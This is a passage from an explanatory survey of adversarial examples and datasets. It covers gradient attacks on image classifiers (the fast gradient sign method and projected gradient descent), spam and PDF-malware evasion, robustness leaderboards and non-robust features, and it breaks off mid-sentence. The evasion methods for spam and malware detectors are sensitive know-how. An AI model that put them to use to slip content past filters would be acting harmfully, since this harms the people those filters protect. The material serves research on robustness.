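# Adversarial datasets as robustness tests: from altered images to language benchmarks

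## Test sets, classifiers and the idea of a worst case

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input designed or selected to make a model err. The term became widely known after researchers found in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. An adversarial dataset is a fixed collection of items that its makers altered, selected or wrote so that some model does badly on them. Such datasets differ from ordinary test sets and are common in language research, where they test robustness, or how well a model's performance holds up when its inputs differ from those it was trained on.

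### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts its numerical parameters using examples that people have already labeled correctly. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. With only two labels, as in a spam filter, a single score and a threshold are enough.

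To adjust the parameters one needs a measure of how wrong the model is on a given example, and this is the loss function. The usual choice for neural networks, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the loss as $L(\theta, x, y)$, for parameters $\theta$, input $x$ and recorded label $y$. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the expected loss

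$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the examples come. Nobody has access to $\mathcal{D}$ itself, so in practice one minimises the average loss over the training examples.

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each variable. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to find which way to move each one so that the loss falls. Someone who wants the model to fail can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each pixel or other input feature, and it gives the small changes to the input that would raise the loss fastest.

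Suppose a toy spam filter starts every message at a score of −1. It adds 2 if the message contains "free" and 1 if it contains "offer", and subtracts 1.5 for "meeting" and 1 for "minutes". A positive total means spam. A message with "free" and "offer" scores 2. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is the list of word weights, so a spammer who knows it will add "meeting" and "minutes". The score drops to −0.5, and the message gets through with its advertisement intact. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can't be partly added, so for text the gradient is only a guide to which whole change to try.

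### The held-out test set

Researchers ordinarily check whether training has worked by holding back part of the data. Potts (2020) lists the steps in *Adversarial testing*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford. Researchers create a dataset by a single process, divide it into separate training and test sets, and develop the system on the training set alone. They measure accuracy on the test set only after development is over, and report the result as an estimate of how well the system generalises.

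The method works because the training and test items come from the same source. The test set is therefore a random sample of the items the model would meet if that source kept producing them, so ordinary sampling theory applies. In a paper on image classifiers, Recht and colleagues (2019) calculate that with 10,000 test items, the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way.

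This holds only if the model does not depend on the test items. Researchers routinely break this condition by reporting on the same public test sets year after year and keeping whatever scores well. Hardt and Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), point out that if one picks the model with the smallest test error, that error will underestimate the true one, sometimes by a lot. To see how far published scores would hold up, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, keeping as close as they could to the original sources. Accuracy fell by much more than sampling error could explain, but the models kept their order. Other researchers have since found that rankings also stay stable under various other changes of data. But according to *Position* (2025), a paper against judging AI systems by tests made for people, accuracies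 on the old and new test sets can also be uncorrelated or even inversely related. A held-out score is therefore better evidence of how models rank than of how accurate they are, and even the ranking may not hold after a large change in the data.

### Average case and worst case

A held-out score is an average over test items as they happen to come. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 items correctly, so its standard accuracy, the share of unaltered items it gets right, is 95 percent. Suppose also that the rules allow certain changes to each item, such as replacing one word with a synonym, and that for 90 of those 95 items at least one permitted change leads the model to a wrong answer. If an adversary finds such a change for each of the 90 items, the model's adversarial accuracy, the share of items it still gets right after the adversary's changes, is 5 percent.

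Both figures are correct, and they can differ this much even when the damaging changes are very rare. Suppose each item allows 1,000 changes, and only one of them defeats the model on each of the 90 vulnerable items. Someone who altered every item at random would cause, on average, 0.09 extra errors in the whole test, and would measure an accuracy of 94.9 percent. Finding the failures takes a search, so they need not be obvious from the error on held-out data, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

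Mądry and colleagues put the worst case into the training objective itself. They let $\mathcal{S}$ stand for the perturbation set, the changes that the adversary may make, and replace the loss on each example by the highest loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can produce:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The attacker tries to find the maximum loss, $L_{\text{worst}}$, separately for each example. The trainer then looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the expected value of $L_{\text{worst}}$ across examples.

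Two parts of the formula matter a great deal when the inputs are sentences. First, the label $y$ stays the same while the input changes, so the formula assumes that every permitted change leaves the recorded answer correct, a property called validity. This assumption is safe for images if no pixel moves by more than a barely visible amount, but adding a single "not" to a sentence can change the correct answer. Second, nobody in practice computes the "max" exactly for a large network. Researchers run a search instead, and a weak search misses damaging changes, so the adversarial accuracy it yields is an upper bound on the true one.

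Whether average or worst-case accuracy is the better guide depends on what the model will face. If nobody chooses inputs to fool the model, the average of 95 percent reflects its users' experience far better than the worst case of 5 percent. If somebody gains from the model's errors, the average is much less useful. The choice of measure can also change which classifier ranks higher. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength. They draw two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate of the two as the attack grows stronger.

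### Spam and malware

People were trying to make classifiers fail well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary in which each side can gain or lose. The adversary loses something with every change to a message and gains if the message passes as legitimate, so it stops before the losses exceed the gain. For example, a spammer won't change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything.

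Dalvi and colleagues ran their experiments on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, it let through 94 of the unaltered spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, so it classified almost 97 percent of all the mail correctly. They then simulated a spammer who had full knowledge of the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. All 481 spam messages got through. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, 408 did. A second filter, designed to anticipate these changes, missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. This recovery is impressive, but it depended on each side knowing the penalties the other faced and on the simulated spammer not knowing that the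 filter had changed. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption of full knowledge and gave efficient methods for an attacker to learn enough about a linear filter to evade it.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online since 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the input gradient to extend evasion to nonlinear classifiers. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and moves step by step down the gradient of a "maliciousness" score $g(x)$, looking for the lowest-scoring sample $x$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of $x^0$. They tried this on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding content is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. An attacker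 without access to the detector could train a substitute on only 100 samples, attack that, and succeed nearly as often against the original. This is an early example of transfer, in which inputs made to fool one model tend to fool others too.

The same experiments show that a failed attack does not prove a detector is robust. Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other detectors because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient provided little direction for the search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the samples towards typical legitimate files, evasion became much easier. Biggio and Roli describe a similar case. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025 percent of malicious files against a nonlinear detector, and they took this as evidence that such models were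 robust. But their attack was suited to linear models, and they later used the gradient method to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable as well.

According to Biggio and Roli, the study of altered images began in parallel with this work and from different premises: the security researchers wanted to know how to evade a detector, while those who found that image classifiers were fragile were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. Gilmer and colleagues likewise judge that most later work on defending image classifiers developed without close connections to the security tradition. In that tradition, the attacker's own interest kept the examples valid, because a spam message that no longer advertises and a virus that no longer runs are of no use to their makers. A researcher who alters the items of a reading test has no such safeguard and has to check in some other way that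 the answers are still right.

### Language tasks and pretrained models

In reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question and must find the answer. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write its 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of text in the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?", asked about a passage on rain and snow, is "gravity". The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for words that overlap with a recorded answer. People scored 86.8 percent, and the best model in the original paper scored 51.0 percent. The articles were split at random, with 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for development and testing. A model is therefore tested on new articles, but the questions come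 from the same pool of workers following the same instructions.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false (contradiction). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed these examples to the workers who wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a collection of some 570,000 pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. For about a tenth of the pairs, they collected judgments from five people. At least three agreed on a label in 98 percent of cases, but all five agreed in only 58 percent, so some labels are open to dispute even before anyone alters a sentence. MultiNLI is a later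 collection of the same type that covers more varied kinds of text.

The remaining task is multiple-choice sentence completion. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gives the opening "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the model has to choose "nervously sets her fingers on the keys" over three less sensible endings, so random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy.

In all these datasets, the training and test items come from the same source, so they share its quirks, including annotation artifacts (unintended patterns that give away the answer). A held-out test cannot expose a model that relies on them.

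The models being tested changed abruptly at the end of 2018. Until then, researchers had mostly built a separate design for each task and trained much of it on that task's labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), released in October, introduced a model trained in two stages. In pretraining, one large network learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, with no human labels, mainly by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, the network was trained briefly on the labelled examples of a single task, which took an hour or so on specialised hardware. BERT reached an F1 of 93.2 on version 1.1 of SQuAD and an accuracy of 86.7 percent on MultiNLI. In July 2019, *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT's basic design could do considerably better when trained for longer and on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes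 against 16). These dates matter for the history of adversarial datasets because a dataset made to defeat the models of early 2018 was being used to test very different models by the end of that year.

Potts compares the steps of an adversarial evaluation with those of a standard one. In the adversarial version, the original dataset may come from anywhere, and the test uses new examples suspected or known to be hard for the system. The score is still reported as an estimate of how well the system generalises. The usual reason for trusting that estimate no longer applies, however, because items chosen for their difficulty are not a random sample of what users would meet. A score of 40 percent on them does not mean that the model fails 60 percent of the time elsewhere. The score is also not a worst case unless the search covered every permitted change. According to *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*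 (2022), the holdout method gives static test sets a scientific foundation, but theory offers little guidance for benchmarks that alternate between building models and collecting new data.

A low score may also have either of two explanations: the model may be unable to learn what the test demands, or its training data may never have contained it. Potts puts the choice as "Model failing or dataset failing?" in *Analysis methods in NLP*. Throughout their history, adversarial datasets have raised the question of what a test made to defeat a model can show about that model.

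## Imperceptible changes to images: the original definition and its widening

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name "adversarial examples" to images altered to make a network misclassify them, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of what deep networks learn. A tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows, so a network that classifies the original correctly should also classify the changed version correctly. To test this, they looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong label they had chosen.

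### The smallest change that alters the answer

Let $x$ be an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, let $f(x)$ be the label that the network gives it, and let $l$ be some other label. The task is to find the change $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the length of $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first condition requires the network to assign the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel within the permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised $c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)$ instead, within the same pixel range. Minimising the loss term moves the network's output towards the label $l$, the other term keeps the change small, and $c$ sets the balance. They tried different values of $c$ until the network gave the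 altered image the label $l$.

The correct label appears nowhere in this problem. The method simply assumes that a small enough $r$ leaves it as it was.

The search succeeded for every image on every network tested. The best-known results come from AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. It labelled altered copies of several ordinary pictures, and every copy was labelled "ostrich" although it looked the same as the original. The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel.

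They then tested whether images altered to fool one network would also fool others. They trained several classifiers on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They altered the training images until a given classifier got all of them wrong, then showed the same images to the others. Some of their results appear below, with the classifiers' errors on unaltered images for comparison.

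| Images shown | Error of linear classifier | Error of network with 100+100 hidden units | Error of network with 200+200 hidden units | Error of autoencoder-based classifier | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Altered to fool the linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Altered to fool the 100+100 network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
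| Altered to fool the 200+200 network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Altered to fool the autoencoder-based classifier | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Stronger random noise | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

Random noise did far less damage than changes found by search, even when the noise was several times larger. In a more extreme case, noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but 51 percent of the classifications were still correct. Changes of about 0.06 found by search left none correct. The damage therefore depends mainly on the direction of the change, and random noise almost never takes a harmful direction.

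The evidence for transfer is more mixed than the paper's summary ("a relatively large fraction") suggests. Images made to fool the larger network raised the smaller one's error from 0 to 20.3 percent, but the effect in the other direction was only 6.6 percent, and the autoencoder-based classifier was barely affected. Larger changes transferred better. Completely fooling one heavily constrained linear classifier, not in the table, required an average distortion of 0.14, and those images fooled both networks nearly half the time.

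Szegedy and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training images. The second network misclassified 5.9 percent of the images altered to fool the first, compared with 2.1 percent of unaltered test images. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the error rose to 43 percent, while random noise of that size gave 2.7 percent. The two networks had no training images in common, so at least part of the weakness must come from something else they shared, such as the task or the way they learned it.

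### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such tiny changes might work because the inputs that cause errors lie in extremely improbable pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which applies even to a linear classifier.

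A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the change to the input, then

$$w^{\top}(x+\eta) = w^{\top}x + w^{\top}\eta .$$

Suppose no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker does best by raising every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by the same amount, which is to say $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. All the contributions then push the same way. With $n$ input values and a mean weight size of $m$ (no longer the number of pixels), the score shifts by

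$$w^{\top}\eta = \epsilon\, m\, n .$$

The limit $\epsilon$ on each value is the same however many values there are, but the shift grows with their number.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n$ = 150,528 input values. If the mean weight size $m$ is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the score can shift by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, this is enough to turn 99 percent confidence in the right label into more than 99 percent confidence in the wrong one. Random noise has much less effect because its signs are random and most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03, which is nearly 400 times smaller.

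Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers make them nearly so because that makes them easier to train. If so, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input can stand in for the weights:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient calculation per image, whereas the earlier method ran a whole optimisation for each. It gives the most damaging change possible for a linear classifier with two labels, and an approximation of that change for a deep network.

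The approximation was good enough to make models misclassify most of the altered images. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a simple linear classifier got 99.9 percent of the altered test digits wrong. A maxout network, a more capable type that normally misclassified about 1 percent, got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another maxout network got 87.15 percent wrong at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

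A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that each MNIST pixel in effect records either ink or no ink, so people can easily read the altered digits. This standard was already looser than the one behind the ostrich pictures, because it allowed people to notice the change as long as they could still give the right answer.

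The linear account could also explain transfer. If only the direction of the change matters, the damaging inputs fill broad regions, and classifiers that have learned similar weights will share many of these regions. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network and a linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 84.6 percent of the digits that fooled both. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it responds strongly only near particular points, agreed with the maxout network on 54.3 percent of the digits that fooled both. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of transfer, though not all of it.

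### Training on the altered images

Both groups also tried using the failures as training data. Szegedy and colleagues compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding the training examples a model gets wrong and giving them more weight in further training. They kept a pool of altered digits, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training set. Test error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent using a standard method of preventing overfitting. However, each altered digit took a lot of computation to produce.

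The fast gradient sign method removed most of the computation needed to produce altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of its loss on the original image and its loss on a version altered to fool the network at that point in training. The maxout network's error on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Error on unaltered test digits also fell slightly, to an average of 0.78 percent for a larger network. Adding random noise of the same size during training was almost useless, leaving errors of 86.2 and 90.4 percent on altered digits in two versions of the experiment. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, it was still confident, at 81.4 percent on average.

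The figure of 17.9 percent comes from an attack that takes a single step, and a more thorough search might have found more failures. The later standard is the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, which minimises the expected worst-case loss $L_{\text{worst}}$ and uses a stronger search to approximate it. As Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe it, the search starts from a random change within the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ and takes repeated small steps:

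$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step is a fast gradient sign step of size $\alpha$, after which the projection $\text{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. The procedure is called projected gradient descent, although it increases the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, and estimate that each training iteration requires nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

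### Doubts about the linear explanation

The calculation is sound for linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly tested whether it also describes deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to locate every boundary between regions along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its fast gradient sign version crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas under the strict linear account both images should lie in the same region.

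The slope also changed from piece to piece. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the path away from it by more than 250 percent on average. This counts against even a weaker form of the explanation, which would need the slope to stay about the same. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones, so they were more linear. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The fast gradient sign method still works because it only needs a direction in which the loss rises, so its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

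A later explanation is that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the right label on ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer another in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, based on the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They estimated how many independent directions this set extends in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Such a set nearly fills the space of images, so any image is close to some member of it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, though even the most robust were at about 250. Nobody had trained these networks to lower the dimension, so this correlation can't show that doing so would make them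 robust.

### From small changes to anything an attacker might submit

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against small changes to images, often citing security as the motivation. Gilmer and colleagues asked how realistic this work was. They used the wider definition of an adversarial example, which is any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an existing item. They then set out five possible rules for what an attacker may submit, and looked for a real case of each.

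| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given item, changed so that people cannot tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to escape automatic detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that gives a voice assistant a command |
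| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the first two rules involve an original item. A spammer, for example, composes a message from scratch. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with an obvious change to the picture. Most work on defences comes closest to the first rule, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service where an attacker would really have to obey it. They described the problems studied in this work as "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern.

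Papers on defences often warned that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But the attacker could also knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which is easier and always works. The car's designers have to allow for missing signs anyway.

They also objected to the usual practice of judging closeness by a limit on pixel changes, because it poorly reflects what people see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but changes many pixel values by a lot, while other changes of the same measured size are obvious.

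The criticism is convincing about security, but Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there may be other reasons to study small changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists several, including interpretability and better performance when a model is transferred to a new task. The wider definition also matters for language because it covers questions written from scratch to fool a model. The 2013 definition excludes these questions, since they are not altered versions of an original.

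### Robustness scores in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers are still far from robust, even to small changes. RobustBench was set up because it was unclear which of thousands of papers described real progress and which overestimated it. It scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and supplements these scores with results from attacks designed for particular models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's entries with the best ordinary classifiers. The leading robust models stood as follows in July 2026.

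| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Adversarial accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same model | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so the scores had not changed for some time. Part of the gap in standard accuracy exists because robust and ordinary models differ in design. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the robust models' standard accuracy was on average 8.5 percentage points lower.

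Networks usually have almost no robustness without special training. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a standard accuracy of 94.78 percent and an adversarial accuracy of zero. Simple attacks still work. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, changed the predictions of ordinary ImageNet networks by adding the output of one small image filter, a grid of nine numbers, to every picture. They report success rates of 30 to 80 percent in the abstract and 45 to 94 percent in the introduction. Once they had tuned the filter, they needed no further access to the network, and the filter transferred well to other networks.

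Scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best CIFAR-10 score from 71 to 74 percent by using more computation and using it more efficiently. From the trend they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. In a small study, they then showed people images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model. People also agreed with the recorded labels only about 90 percent of the time, because some images no longer looked like what they were labeled as. The attack had changed the right answer for roughly one image in ten, even under a strict pixel limit, so a score of 75 percent is better judged against 90 than against 100.

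A high score does not mean that a model classifies images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial accuracies between 42.2 and 62.3 percent and generated 1,008 images to which two of them gave different labels with high confidence. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them about 86 percent of the time. The classifiers' average was 50 percent by design, because one of the two always matches the person's answer, but the experiment also showed that no classifier was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 further robust models that were not used to make the images. They matched people's choices 67.3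 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent agreement between one person and another.

### What the image definition takes for granted

The original definition and the practices that developed around it depend on seven assumptions, each of which can fail when the test items are sentences or exam questions.

1. The model classifies the starting item correctly. Otherwise the change can't be the cause of the error.
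2. The true label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to asking for labels on new items and getting them from a "heuristic labeler" that copies the label of the nearest known item. Nobody looks at the new item to see whether the copied label fits.
3. The altered item stays close to the original, by some measure that a computer can apply. Pixel limits are a crude measure, but they are easy to state and to enforce.
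4. People are the standard. The model's answer counts as an error because people would still give the original one.
5. The adversary responds to the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because the defender can then collect the attacker's inputs and train on them.
6. Transfer is a sign of shared weakness. If inputs made to fool one model also fool another, researchers take this as evidence that both have learned the same flaw. The inference is stronger when the models have different designs and training data.
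7. Training on the failures repairs the model. For image classifiers this has worked in part, at a cost in computation and usually in standard accuracy, and the best of them still get about a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 images wrong.

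## Predictive but fragile features: why accurate models can be easy to fool

The first explanations of adversarial examples attributed them to faults in the networks. Szegedy and colleagues suspected rare pockets of error among ordinary images, and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that networks behave too much like linear classifiers. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT argued that part of the cause lies in the data. They argued that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice and a very small change can reverse. Ordinary training does not steer a network away from these patterns, so a network may be easy to fool because it has learned to be accurate.

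### One reliable feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the argument with an artificial task that one can work out by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. The other $d$ features are noise with a slight lean towards the label:

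$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$ is the normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 percent of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only $x_1$, which is right 95 percent of the time.

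Suppose an adversary may move every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the averaging classifier wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. The shift is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature, and it hardly affects $x_1$, whose values are 1 and −1. As in the linear argument, many small changes add up, but here the classifier is fragile because its accuracy comes from combining many weak features.

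No other classifier can escape the problem on this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-e$, its adversarial accuracy against changes of $2\eta$ or more per feature is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99 percent standard accuracy therefore has at most 19 percent adversarial accuracy, and one with 96 percent has at most 76 percent.

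Counting 10,000 items shows why. In about 500 of them, $x_1$ has the wrong sign while the weak features point to the correct label. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it can follow $x_1$ in at most 100 of these 500 conflicts, or one in five. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label in every item. In 9,500 items they now conflict with a correct $x_1$, and the classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the earlier ones. It therefore still follows $x_1$ in at most one case in five, which gives at most 1,900 correct answers, or 19 percent.

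More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. But the result does depend on how Tsipras and colleagues set up the task. The reliable feature must sometimes be wrong, since with $p = 1$ a classifier could use it alone and be perfect. The adversary must also be able to move each weak feature by the full distance between the means of the two classes. Even on this task, a robust classifier gives up little accuracy, since one that uses only $x_1$ scores 95 percent with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training finds this solution for a standard type of linear classifier. With 10,000 features and $\eta$ at least 0.04, ordinary training instead gives more than 99 percent standard accuracy and less than 1 percent adversarial accuracy.

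They looked for the same pattern in real images. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when they had few training images, especially of MNIST digits, as extra data would, but it lowered standard accuracy when they used the full training sets. An ordinary linear classifier on MNIST gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while a robust one gave none to pixels below a certain level of correlation.

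### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea from the artificial task to image datasets in general. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. For a task with labels +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some $\rho > 0$

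$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label, but under attack its expected correlation falls below zero. In the artificial task, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, and a shift of 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The same shift lowers the correlation of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The ordinary training loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

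The definition is too broad. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one produces a feature that satisfies it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. The case for non-robust features therefore depends mainly on two altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set.

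### A training set with the fragile patterns removed

The first version is meant to contain only robust features. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues let an adversarially trained network choose them. The values in the network's last layer before the output, written $g(x)$, are the features it uses to classify an image $x$. To make a new version of $x$, they start from a different training image, chosen without regard to the label of $x$, and adjust its pixels step by step to minimise

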